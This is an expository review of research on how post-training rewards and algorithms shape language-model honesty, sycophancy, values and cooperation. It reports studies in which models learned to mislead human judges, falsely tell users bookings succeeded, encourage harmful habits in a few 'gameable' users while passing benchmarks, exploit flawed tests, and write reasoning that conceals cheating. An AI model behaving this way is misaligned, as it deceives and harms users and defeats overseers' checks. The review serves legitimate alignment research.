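The outputs barely improved in accuracy. When the team kept PPO but rewarded only true correctness, accuracy rose and wrong outputs misled people much less often. This suggests that the original reward was the cause. On the story task, however, the correctness reward did not depend on the arguments, and people often found them too weak for them to decide either way.

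The result became a standard example of how RLHF can go wrong, but a later check of the code weakened the evidence for it. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code cut the stories to 482 tokens, although they average about 5,000. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to identify the right answer. The reward models saw only the question, the options and the argument, without any of the story. The model can't learn to answer correctly in this set-up, and the reward can hardly favour anything except arguments that sound right. The original paper's first author replied that leaving out the story was deliberate, because human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either.

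Chandna and colleagues reran the story task with the Chatbot Arena reward, but supplied the full stories, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The missing text explains why the model failed to improve, but the newer model or the reasoning step may explain why the original pattern disappeared. The follow-up test therefore does not support their conclusion that the missing text caused the whole problem.

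They did not repeat the study with human judges, so the remaining errors could still have become more persuasive. They also did not retrain the programming model, where the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. The original numbers are therefore a poor guide to ordinary RLHF, but better evidence of what happens when the judge can't check the answer.

### Learning which users to manipulate

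Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, replaced paid raters with users simulated by language models. The researchers started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, which already had safety training, and repeatedly trained it with KTO on the simulated users' positive and negative ratings of its latest conversations. For example, some users asked for help with a booking that was bound to fail and gave poor ratings if the assistant admitted the error. The model learned to say the booking had succeeded.

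In conversations resembling therapy, the team made only some users "gameable", meaning that they gave high ratings when the model encouraged their harmful habits. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise and encourage them, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original. An average over typical users would miss the harm because the model had learned from the reward to confine it to a few.

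Changing the data helped less than the researchers expected. Harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations persisted even when up to 75% of the training data came from ordinary safety datasets, although benchmark scores improved. In the booking task, using another model to filter out harmful conversations stopped the assistant from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead.

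Williams and colleagues expect any training method to give the same result, because they see imperfect feedback as the root cause. In a preliminary experiment, they replaced KTO with a version of expert iteration, in which a model learns by imitating its own best responses, and got similar results. Chandna and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with this study, accept that the incentive to mislead is real and say it has already affected products trained on user feedback. They distinguish this from feedback by paid annotators, because a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge it, whereas a user's own messages can reveal how to win that user's approval.

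### Confidence after a reward for agreement

A reward for false agreement might also damage calibration. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* used GRPO to reward Qwen3-8B for agreeing with planted wrong answers, with a bonus of up to 0.5 for confident language. It then measured the model's confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions in which no user suggested an answer.

The measure was expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy across groups of questions, weighted by the size of each group. If a model is 80% confident on a group of questions and gets 70% of them right, the gap for that group is ten percentage points. The error was 9.7 points before training and 10.3 after, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.38). After ordinary SFT on correct answers, it was 9.9.

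The experiment gives no good evidence that sycophancy training damaged calibration. The paper suggests that the training left some lasting damage, because a standard statistical correction reduced the error to 4.2 points for the sycophantic model and 3.7 for the SFT model. But the sycophantic model still did better than the original model it was trained from, which had an error of 6.0 after the same correction. The experiment doesn't rule out damage from stronger training, because the reward had changed this model only slightly.

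### Does cheating spread?

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that learning to cheat on programming tasks could lead models to misbehave in unrelated evaluations. Its study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, trained models in programming environments from the company's own production training, where they could earn reward by exploiting flaws in the tests. Anthropic found it could limit this wider misbehaviour by preventing the cheating, making safety training more varied, or telling the model during training that such cheating was acceptable.

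The last remedy, inoculation prompting, changes the training prompt but not the reward or the algorithm. The model still learns to cheat, but the cheating no longer breaks an instruction or an expectation. If this works, how far the cheating spreads to other behaviour depends partly on how the model interprets it, which a comparison of rewards and algorithms leaves out.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the result with open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. They trained the models with a variant of GRPO, mainly rewarding them for passing tests. Some models learned about the flaws from a prompt that forbade exploiting them, and others from synthetic documents before reinforcement learning began. As a control, they ran the same training with the flaws removed.

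Most models learned to cheat, but their other misbehaviour varied widely. In one run, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 misbehaved 65% of the time on a test where it could frame a colleague, but no more than 5.5% of the time on three others. In a second run that differed only in its random seed, the rate on the first test was 39%. The control model had also drifted slightly towards misbehaviour, so the effect of cheating is less clear for this model than for the 32-billion-parameter one. In two of the four models, the documents alone raised misbehaviour before any reinforcement learning.

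Inoculation prompting did not clearly help. The 7-billion-parameter model learned to cheat under all six prompts the team compared, and runs with inoculation prompts had the highest rates of misbehaviour on two tests. Golechha and colleagues suggest that open models may associate cheating less strongly with bad character than Claude does, or have a weaker sense of themselves as the one cheating, but they have not tested either explanation.

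They also found a possible side effect of the KL penalty. Models trained with β at 0.02 cheated about as often as models trained without a penalty, but their written reasoning more often described an honest attempt at the problem. The penalty may have kept the reasoning close to the reference model's while the reward changed the final code. The evidence comes from a few pairs of runs, but the effect would matter to anyone who relies on a model's reasoning to detect cheating.

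Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) showed in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* that ordinary fine-tuning, without reinforcement learning, can make bad behaviour spread beyond the training task. When Golechha and colleagues repeated one of the paper's experiments by fine-tuning the larger Olmo model on insecure code, its average misalignment score rose by about four percentage points.

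### Training one value and changing others

Developers also deliberately train models to show values such as honesty or empathy. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026), Arora, Schluter and colleagues examined what else this training changes. They trained eight models from the OLMo, Llama and Mistral families with DPO. For each of 15 values, they collected preference pairs in which only one response expressed the value, then marked that response as chosen, even if the original raters had rejected it.

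Training for one value often strengthened related ones. Models trained for creativity expressed more innovation, and those trained for justice expressed more fairness. Models refused harmful requests more often after training for empathy, honesty, legality or privacy. They refused less often after training for violence or deception, and even less often after training for creativity. Training for any of the 15 values made the models' language more empathetic and validating. Scores in mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed, so capability tests would not have revealed these effects.

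It is less clear that training caused the differences in the refusal tests, because Arora and colleagues combined the training with a system prompt that told the model to express the value, and compared it with the original model. The table shows how often two versions of Mistral expressed the intended value in essays and other writing, averaged over all 15 values.

| Model | Neither | Prompt only | Training only | Both |
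|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.6% | 1.9% | 10.5% | 26.2% |
| Instruct (already post-trained) | 2.8% | 42.9% | 4.5% | 48.8% |

For the Instruct model, the prompt produced most of the effect, so it may also have caused many of the side effects. Validating language rose for every value, which could also be because most preference datasets favour it. DPO on a random sample of the same pairs would have tested this. Validating language isn't necessarily sycophantic, because a response can be warm and still correct the user.

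The strength of training mattered as well as its target. When prompting and training were combined, models trained for fairness expressed it in 82% of responses with β at 0.01 and in 39% with β at 0.9. A lower β usually produces a larger effect, though Bhatia and colleagues found the opposite for opinions.

*Side Effects of Character Training* (2026) studied the fuller process that companies use to give a model a set of traits, usually with Constitutional AI. It trained models on several different constitutions and scored each model against all of them. Most models acquired the intended values, but the training also affected other values. Prompting for the same traits could produce different effects from training, and adding a prompt to a trained model could reduce some of the harmful effects of training.

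### How artificial the rewards are

No developer sets out to reward a model for betraying a partner or endorsing planted errors, so the effect sizes in these experiments are weak evidence about released products. Some of the training was also unusually unconstrained. Piche and colleagues, for instance, used no KL penalty in the prisoner's dilemma and a very small one in the other games.

An exaggerated reward is still a reasonable way to find out whether a behaviour can spread, because it makes the cause clear and real rewards can contain weaker versions of the same flaw. Williams and colleagues' result for 2% of users is important here, since it requires only a few people to give the kind of ratings the study simulated. Anthropic's study is harder to dismiss as artificial because its programming environments came from real training, though its models learned about the flaws from prompts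 or documents the researchers had added.

The story experiment shows that realistic data does not guarantee a realistic reward. The reward model was trained on real votes from Chatbot Arena, but it had to score answers about stories it had never seen. Having enough information to recognise a good answer may matter more for a reward model than being trained on data from real people.

### Reward against algorithm

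There is strong evidence that rewards shape behaviour beyond capability. Tennant and colleagues reversed a model's behaviour by changing a simple reward formula. Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness, which reduced the number of people misled. Both kept PPO as the training algorithm. Similar problems appeared under several algorithms. Models learned selfish play with PPO and GRPO, and manipulation with KTO and, in a preliminary test, expert iteration.

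These similarities are not a controlled comparison, because the models, tasks and settings also differed. When researchers changed the algorithm but kept the reward, expert iteration made little difference to manipulation, while Advantage Alignment made a large difference to cooperation.

A developer choosing between PPO and DPO would need a comparison of both methods under each of two rewards, but none of these studies made one. This comparison would not be expensive to run. Tennant and colleagues' rewards are simple rules that can rank any two moves, so the same rules could supply both the scores for PPO and the preference pairs for DPO. Researchers could then test the trained models on the Dictator Game and the other tests that Jiao and colleagues used.

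## Honesty and values across the training stages of open models

Experiments with invented rewards can show that a reward could cause a behaviour, but not whether this happens in the training recipes developers use. Open models let researchers check, because some developers, notably the Allen Institute for AI with OLMo and Tülu 3, publish a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) after each stage of training. Researchers can give the same test to the base model and to the checkpoints saved after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, and see at which stage a behaviour appears.

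Comparing checkpoints can show at which stage of one training recipe honesty changed. It can't show that the algorithm caused the change, because the data and settings also differ between stages and each stage starts from the model the previous one produced.

### How far a claim moves an answer

Researchers have disagreed for years about where sycophancy comes from. Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. Others blame post-training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure sycophancy. They tested 13 checkpoints of 7 or 8 billion parameters from five model lineages. They had a checkpoint from every training stage for OLMo-2 and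 Tülu 3, but only the base and released models for Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral.

The team took multiple-choice questions from four datasets and showed each one alone and with a sentence in front of it, such as "I think the answer is B". Some 40 sentences varied the speaker, the speaker's reliability and the strength of the claim. The team then read the probability that the model gave to each letter. For a model whose own answer is $a$ and a claim that names option $x$, two quantities matter:

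$$\text{lead}=\log\frac{p(a)}{p(x)},\qquad \text{push}=\text{lead without the claim}-\text{lead with the claim}$$

The lead measures how strongly the model favours its answer, and the push measures how much the claim reduces that lead. The model can switch to $x$ only if the push is at least as large as the lead. In the invented example below, a base model and its post-trained version both answer correctly without the claim, and the same wrong claim gives both a push of 2.

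| Model | Right option before | Wrong option before | Lead before | Lead after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 60% | 20% | 1.1 | −0.9 | Switches to the wrong answer |
| Post-trained | 95% | 1% | 4.6 | 2.6 | Keeps the right answer |

The user's claim had the same influence on both models, multiplying the odds of the wrong option against the right one by about 7.4. The post-trained model changed fewer answers because it started with a stronger preference for the right option, so counting changed answers would make it look more honest. If its own answer had been wrong and the user's right, an equally strong preference for its own answer would have prevented the correction.

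Real models behaved similarly. Post-training multiplied the lead by about two to twenty, depending on the lineage and dataset. Released models changed fewer answers than their base models, even though they were no harder to push. Size did not have the same effect. On one prompt format, the 70-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 had a typical lead of 3.5, while the 8-billion-parameter post-trained version had one of 5.0.

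Base models also deferred to sources in much the same order as the released models trained from them. They deferred more to a professor than to a stranger who is nearly always wrong, and more to an insistent user than to a hesitant one. Yao and colleagues made ten such comparisons for each of five pairs of base and released models on four datasets, and the same source had more influence on both models in 196 of 200 cases. The researchers conclude that deference to a claim in the prompt comes from pretraining.

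Some of this is hardly deference, though, because merely mentioning an option ("One of the listed options is B") had between half and all of the effect of the professor's claim. In base models, a professor's claim or the user's own opinion added only about one unit of log-odds to the effect of a mention. Post-training raised this to between two and four units in OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but left it roughly unchanged in Llama 3.1 and Tülu 3. Deference may therefore begin in pretraining, but some post-training recipes strengthen it considerably.

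### Giving way in conversation

Yao and colleagues also tested how a model responds when a user questions its correct answer. After the model answered correctly, the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." This reply gives no reason and suggests no alternative, so it provides very little basis for changing the answer.

Base models mostly kept their answers. The three that the team could measure abandoned at most 20% of their answers at every level of firmness, except for Qwen2.5's more loosely held ones, and almost none of the firmest fifth. The team could not measure OLMo-2's base model because it stopped replying with a letter in the second turn. Every post-trained checkpoint abandoned its answers more often than its base model did at the same level of firmness. The released models abandoned more than half of their most loosely held correct answers and between 6% and 52%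 of their firmest ones.

In the two recipes with intermediate checkpoints, the rate at which the model gave way moved in opposite directions after SFT. In Tülu 3, it was highest after SFT and fell with DPO. In OLMo-2, it rose from SFT to DPO and again in the final model. Both recipes came from the same institute and used DPO, so knowing that a developer used DPO isn't enough to tell whether that stage made the model more or less likely to give way. This fits Blank and colleagues' finding that the source of the preference pairs can determine the direction. The checkpoints alone can't confirm that explanation, because the two recipes also differ in their base models and settings.

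When a user suggested a wrong option before the question, as in "I think the answer is B", post-trained models switched to it on 12–52% of the questions they could answer correctly. When the same sentence came as a reply to their answer, they switched on 61–100%. Most models were only a little less likely to abandon answers they held firmly. OLMo-2 abandoned every one of its firmest answers at every stage, while Qwen2.5 Instruct, the main exception, abandoned about a quarter. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model that treated the user's claim as evidence would give up loosely held answers more readily than firm ones.

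Post-training does not fully explain this behaviour either, since Llama 3.1's base model also switched about half the time when the user named an alternative, regardless of how strongly it had favoured its original answer. These results all come from two-turn exchanges with single-letter answers, so they may not apply to models that reason before they reply.

### How much of the dispute this settles

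Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, reached a different conclusion about claims in the prompt. They tested base and post-trained versions of five model families with seven kinds of misleading cue, including a suggested answer, an irrelevant fact, examples with wrong labels and a fake earlier answer attributed to the model.

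The table gives rates calculated from their counts. For questions that a model answered correctly without the cue, it shows how often the model switched to the cue's answer rather than keeping its own. It excludes switches to any other answer.

| Family | All cues, base | All cues, post-trained | Suggested answer, base | Suggested answer, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3% | 47% | 0.5% | 34% |
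| Gemma 2 9B | 2% | 32% | 2% | 14% |
| Mistral 7B | 7% | 50% | 8% | 37% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 8% | 65% | 7% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54% | 24% | 25% | 13% |

Four of the five base models rarely followed the cues, and Gupta and colleagues conclude that post-training largely creates the susceptibility. They tested intermediate checkpoints only for OLMo-2, where the share of known answers that the model abandoned for the cue's answer rose from 5.3% to 57.7% at SFT, before any preference training.

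Accounting for how firmly models hold their answers makes the conflict between the two sets of results worse. Yao and colleagues suggest that the results are compatible because the rate of changed answers reflects both this firmness and the influence of the claim. But base models hold their answers less firmly, so they should change more answers than post-trained models if a claim influences both about equally. Yao and colleagues found this, while Gupta and colleagues found the reverse in most model families, even though the two studies used similar sentences and shared four families and two datasets. The distinction between prompts and conversation doesn't resolve the conflict either, because Gupta and colleagues left out the "Are you sure?" test.

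The prompt format is a more promising explanation. For suggested answers, only 412 questions met the conditions for the table with Llama 3.1's base model, compared with 2,648 with the post-trained version. Yet the same two models had similar accuracy, 64% and 67%, when Yao and colleagues tested them on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The base model may therefore have struggled with the prompts that Gupta and colleagues used, rather than resisted the cues. For example, a model that always picked the same letter would seem resistant on every question where that letter was correct.

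Gupta and colleagues took prompts on which a post-trained model had either given way to a cue, such as a suggested answer, or resisted it, and tested whether the two groups could be distinguished using the hidden states of its base model. On their measure, guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. For suggested answers, four base models averaged 0.70 with the suggestion in the prompt and 0.54 without it, while the post-trained models scored 0.83. For five other cues, the base models scored little better with the cue than without it. The results support the view that base models already respond internally to a suggested answer, even though they rarely follow it, but don't support extending that view to misleading cues in general.

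Qwen2.5, the exception, also shows that pretraining and post-training are no longer clearly separate. Its developers used post-trained models to filter some of its pretraining text and write some of the rest. Gupta and colleagues think this may explain why the base model follows cues so readily, though they could not test it.

Instruction data in pretraining had a visible effect on sycophancy in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026), which tested 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages. Huang and Cai asked for verdicts on 240 short moral accounts and wrote the model's first verdict themselves, as either "wrong" or "acceptable". They then compared how often the model abandoned that verdict after an opposing opinion from the user and after a neutral remark. At the end of OLMo 3 7B's first pretraining stage, the rate was 24 percentage points higher after the opposing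 opinion. After 2,000 steps on a new mixture that included instruction data, still before post-training, the gap was 59 points. In Apertus 8B, however, most of the rise came at SFT.

Huang and Cai found that most lineages already gave way in conversation before post-training, and that post-training typically raised or lowered the amount by about 11 points, depending on the lineage. This appears to contradict Yao and colleagues, but they tested only correct answers that the models had given themselves, while Huang and Cai used planted verdicts. A base model may treat a verdict that someone else wrote as more text to continue. Even after the neutral remark, OLMo 3 abandoned the planted verdict 46% of the time at the end of its first pretraining stage.

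Other findings still conflict. Yao and colleagues note that the blogger nostalgebraist repeated one of the 2022 opinion tests on OpenAI's base models and found almost no sycophancy. They also cite Genadi and colleagues, who found that small base models abandoned their answers about half the time when merely challenged. Similar tests on other models gave different results, so part of the disagreement probably reflects real differences between base models.

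Average rates also don't show which questions a model changes its answer on. One of Huang and Cai's accounts describes someone who puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. An opposing opinion raised the probability that Hermes 3 would abandon its verdict from 12% to 94%. For Meta's post-trained model, built on the same Llama 3.1 8B base, the probability rose from 49% to 60%.

These patterns mostly form during post-training. Huang and Cai tried to predict the final model's pattern from earlier checkpoints, after allowing for verdicts that changed without pressure. For OLMo 3 7B Instruct, predicting from the SFT checkpoint removed 53% of the remaining error, and predicting from the DPO checkpoint removed 92%. For the Think version, trained to reason at length, the SFT checkpoint was enough to remove 89%, and the DPO checkpoint added only two points. The stage that matters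 most can therefore differ even between two models from the same base.

### Safety values in Olmo 3

The stages can also pull a model's broader values in different directions. Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, tested Olmo-3-7B-Instruct throughout post-training with questions that forced a choice between two values, then ranked the values by fitting the Bradley-Terry model to the results. Safety-related values rose during SFT, whose data included examples chosen to teach safety, and fell during DPO. Bhatia and colleagues had found that standard preference data usually did not change the opinions set by SFT, so this is a counterexample from a real training recipe.

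Sun and colleagues then tried to predict the effect of DPO without running it. For each preference pair, they subtracted the model's activations (its hidden states) for the rejected response from those for the chosen one. They also found a direction in activation space for each value, using example responses that expressed it. In simplified form, the predicted change in a value $v$ is:

$$\widehat{\Delta}_v=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h(y_w^{(i)})-h(y_l^{(i)})\big)\cdot d_v$$

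Here $N$ is the number of pairs, $i$ indexes them, $h$ is the activations, and $d_v$ is the direction for the value. The dot product is large when the chosen responses differ from the rejected ones in the direction of the value.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, with caution in the direction (1, 0) and playfulness in the direction (0, 1). If the average difference between chosen and rejected responses is (−0.4, 0.3), the predictions are −0.4 for caution and 0.3 for playfulness. Only the order of these values is meaningful, so the method predicts that playfulness will increase relative to caution, but not by how much.

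The predicted order matched the real one fairly well, with a Spearman correlation of 0.741, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and about 0 means they are unrelated. A developer could use such a prediction to spot an unwanted shift in a preference dataset before paying for the training run.

The forecast may be less detailed than it looks. Most of the change in values during DPO came from the model refusing less often. Refusing is often the best way to express a safety-related value, so a model that refuses less will express many such values less at once. Sun and colleagues think their method probably detected this single shift instead of many separate ones.

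The method also doesn't explain why the model came to refuse less, and comparing chosen with rejected responses can wrongly predict how training will affect safety. In a test on another dataset, the chosen responses were safer than the rejected ones, yet training made the model less safe, probably because even the chosen responses were less safe than what the model would have written itself.

Separate work also points to the data. Ai2 (the Allen Institute) reports that the interpretability company Goodfire traced a loss of safety during Olmo's preference training to individual examples. Goodfire then tested targeted changes meant to reduce this loss of safety while keeping the capability gains. If particular examples caused the problem, replacing DPO with another preference algorithm might not have prevented it.

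### Less like people

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) describes a further side effect, one that no developer is likely to have written into a training objective. The study tested how well models predict people's responses in psychology experiments. Its dataset, Psych-201, contains about 26 million responses from 208,021 participants, in tasks ranging from recognising English words to playing economic games. A model reads the transcript of a session and assigns a probability to each response the participant made.

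The score is the average negative log of that probability, so lower is better. If a participant pressed E and the model had given E a probability of 70%, that response scores 0.36. At 40%, it scores 0.92.

Base models predicted people better than their post-trained versions did in almost every direct comparison, across the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. Binz and colleagues express the gap as Cohen's d, a difference divided by the spread of the data. The average gap was 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to process images, all below the 0.2 that conventionally counts as small. But the gap for instruction-tuned Qwen models grew over four generations, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04, 0.13 and then 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models got better at predicting people.

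Binz and colleagues found that the most likely answers of post-trained models also matched people's actual choices less often than before. Putting too much probability on the most likely answer wouldn't change which answer that is, so it can't be the only cause of the gap. The gap was largest in tasks about language and reasoning, and they suggest that training for correct reasoning overwrites the human errors and shortcuts that base models pick up from text.

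A model can become more honest while becoming less human-like, for instance by no longer repeating a common mistake. Losing human-likeness matters mainly to researchers who use models to stand in for people, and further training does not always cause it. Centaur, fine-tuned on records of human choices, became better at predicting human behaviour in new tasks (d = 0.28). Training on different data reversed the effect, but the study did not compare SFT with DPO or test different algorithms on the same data.

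### Confidence after post-training

Earlier work, including OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, found that base models are well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that post-training makes their calibration worse. The measurements by Yao and colleagues suggest the same. The table shows accuracy on MMLU and whether the typical gap between the model's two top-ranked answers grew at each stage. The base model for Tülu 3 is Llama 3.1 8B.

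| Checkpoint | OLMo-2 accuracy | OLMo-2 lead | Tülu 3 accuracy | Tülu 3 lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 56% | – | 64% | – |
| After SFT | 56% | Grew | 63% | Grew |
| After DPO | 58% | Grew | 63% | Grew |
| Final | 57% | Grew | 64% | Unchanged |

Both models' confidence in their answers rose sharply on this test, with no noticeable gain in accuracy. Confidence rose during both SFT and DPO, so preference training is not solely responsible. Across the five released models, the median probability of the most probable answer was between 89% and nearly 100%, while accuracy ranged from 57% to 71%.

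Yao and colleagues caution that they measured firmness, not calibration. The median gives little information about the less confident half of the answers. With four options, the favourite always has a probability of at least 25%, so a median of 89% guarantees an average of only 57%. An average that low would match the weakest model's accuracy. Overconfidence is a much more likely explanation, but we can't tell from these figures how large it is. The figures also describe the probabilities of answer letters, while a user sees only words.

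Most of the released models gave up many of their highest-probability answers as soon as the user named another option, even though they had assigned those answers probabilities close to 1. Users who test a confident reply by suggesting an alternative will therefore often see the model change its answer, even when it was right.

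## Cooperation across the training stages of open models

The common view that post-training makes language models cooperative rests largely on studies in which chat models play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Nicer than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2025) tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 over 100 rounds against opponents that defected at random, some rarely and some often. Overall, the models cooperated at least as much as people do. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were also forgiving, but Llama 3 was uncooperative unless its opponent always cooperated. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) cites an earlier study that attributed GPT-4's cooperation to RLHF.

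That explanation is plausible, since labellers presumably like answers that sound fair and considerate. But these studies tested only finished models, which vary widely. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 of them and found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time in one-shot versions of the game. The rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while in Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. Affonso attributes the differences to each company's training, but without results from the base models, we can't tell what post-training contributed. *M-CARE* (2026) makes the same point and calls for comparisons between base and post-trained versions of one model.

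### Why contributing can pay

The public goods game shows what such a comparison can measure. In a three-player version, each player has one unit to keep or contribute, and the organiser multiplies the pool by 1.8 and splits it equally. Each unit contributed therefore returns 0.6 to every player, including the contributor. The table shows what one player earns.

| Player's choice | Neither of the others contributes | One does | Both do |
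|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Keep | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |

Keeping the unit pays 0.4 more in every column. Yet all three earn 1.8 if everyone contributes and only 1.0 if nobody does.

Repetition can make contributing worthwhile. Suppose the other two players contribute until someone keeps a unit, then stop for good. If $\delta$ is the chance of another round after each one, contributing throughout is at least as good as defecting at once when:

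$$\frac{1.8}{1-\delta}\;\ge\;2.2+\frac{\delta}{1-\delta},\qquad\text{that is, when }\delta\ge\tfrac{1}{3}$$

With a 99% chance of another round, the contributor earns 180 points on average and the defector about 101.

### Seven lineages with short and long histories

*CoopShift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) used this game and six others to compare training stages. It tested three checkpoints from each of seven lineages of open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters: the base model, the model after SFT, and a later one trained on preferences or rewards. Each checkpoint played copies of itself for 200 rounds. The prompt included a stated 99% chance of another round, an instruction to maximise long-run points, and a history of at most the last 2 or the last 40 rounds.

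The team varied how many past rounds the models could see because *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) had found that seeing more rounds lowered cooperation in 18 of 28 combinations of post-trained model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, for instance, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time when it saw two rounds and 21% when it saw eighty.

The next table shows how many percentage points cooperation changed when the visible history grew from 2 rounds to 40. Each figure is an average across the six games with two choices per player.

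| Lineage | Training after SFT | Base | After SFT | After the later training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | DPO | +1.7 | −13.5 | −8.9 |
| SmolLM2 | DPO | 0.0 | −16.1 | −18.1 |
| Tülu 3 | DPO | +1.4 | −6.0 | −12.9 |
| Zephyr | DPO | +1.3 | −2.4 | −4.4 |
| InternLM2 | RLHF | −7.6 | −2.3 | −2.8 |
| Nemotron-Cascade | RLHF | −6.0 | −10.9 | −19.7 |
| DeepSeekMath | GRPO | +0.9 | −5.6 | −9.7 |
| Average | | −1.2 | −8.1 | −10.9 |

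A longer history lowered cooperation in all 14 post-trained checkpoints, and by more than in the base model in every lineage except InternLM2. About 70% of the added decline was already present after SFT. These averages are uncertain because they cover only seven lineages. The reported means and spreads imply a 95% interval of roughly −13.7 to −0.2 points for the change from base to SFT, barely excluding zero. The change after SFT averaged −2.8 points, with an interval of about −6.9 to +1.2, so preference or reward training may not have added to the decline.

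### How a record of past rounds lowers cooperation

Liu, Du and colleagues suggest that a feedback loop may be responsible. When one player withdraws after a defection, its partners see this and respond, and if nobody readily starts contributing again, the group stays stuck. A longer record keeps old defections in view. The earlier experiments support the idea that the record's content matters. When Liu, Li and colleagues replaced the real history with an invented cooperative one of the same length, much of the cooperation returned.

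To separate a model's response to history from the history it creates, Liu, Du and colleagues also gave SFT and later checkpoints the same saved records of public goods games. Seeing the records lowered contributions by 16 points in the SFT models and 22 points in the later ones, compared with hiding them. When the prompt said that this was the final round, the drops were 16 and 12 points. A player who cares only about points should ignore the past in a final round, because keeping the unit pays more whatever the others have done. The models therefore seem to react to past behaviour even when no future reward depends on it. (Hiding the records also shortened the prompt, which may account for part of the difference.)

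SFT can also increase cooperation, depending on the examples used. Liu, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on examples of reasoning about long-term gains in the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, cooperation rose by 15 to 79 points across four games, three of which were not in the training data. They selected the examples for their reasoning, not for the final choice, but 98% ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to cooperate without learning the reasoning.

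### How cooperative the base models were

Both kinds of post-trained checkpoint cooperated less on average than base models in all six two-choice games when 40 rounds were visible. Liu, Du and colleagues treat this as one of their main findings, but the results behind the average are sharply split. The table gives contribution rates in the public goods game when each unit returns 0.6, averaged over groups of three and five.

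| Lineage | Base | After SFT | After the later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 99.8% | 34.6% | 34.8% |
| DeepSeekMath | 98.9% | 34.4% | 3.8% |
| Tülu 3 | 98.5% | 37.7% | 26.9% |
| Zephyr | 47.9% | 55.9% | 90.5% |
| InternLM2 | 37.2% | 43.3% | 48.7% |
| Nemotron-Cascade | 17.7% | 56.3% | 52.9% |
| OLMo 3 | 10.1% | 7.6% | 13.4% |

Three base models contributed almost every time, and they account for all of the average fall. In the other four lineages, the average rose from 28% to 41% after SFT and to 51% after the later training. But in a version of the prisoner's dilemma where players pay to help one another, average cooperation fell in those four lineages too.

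The near-perfect cooperation rates may reflect a bias towards the first option listed, or towards repeating earlier moves, rather than a tendency to cooperate. SmolLM2's base model chose the cooperative action at least 99% of the time in all five games where the players have the same two options, regardless of the payoffs. But in the Traveler's Dilemma, where players name a sum and the lower claim earns a bonus, it nearly always made one of the lowest claims, which is the uncooperative choice. The same biases could also explain results from post-trained models. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026), Qwen 2.5 7B picked "Blue", the cooperative option and the first one listed, in all 100 rounds.

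A base model that doesn't respond to which game it is playing won't respond to the game's history either, which would exaggerate the contrast with post-trained models. The stronger evidence comes from OLMo 3 and Nemotron-Cascade, whose base models clearly behaved differently across games. They almost never took a loss to help others, but nearly always joined a project that rewarded everyone who took part. In both lineages, post-training still made cooperation decline more steeply as the history grew longer.

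Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also found a cooperative tendency in a base model, using a different method. The logit lens estimates a model's next-word prediction after each layer. On prisoner's dilemma prompts, the base version of Llama 3 8B gave "Cooperate" a probability of up to 0.99 and still favoured it at the last layer. In the instruction-tuned version, the probability reached 0.95 but fell to 0.39 at the last layer. They conclude that instruction tuning restrained a tendency that pretraining had produced.

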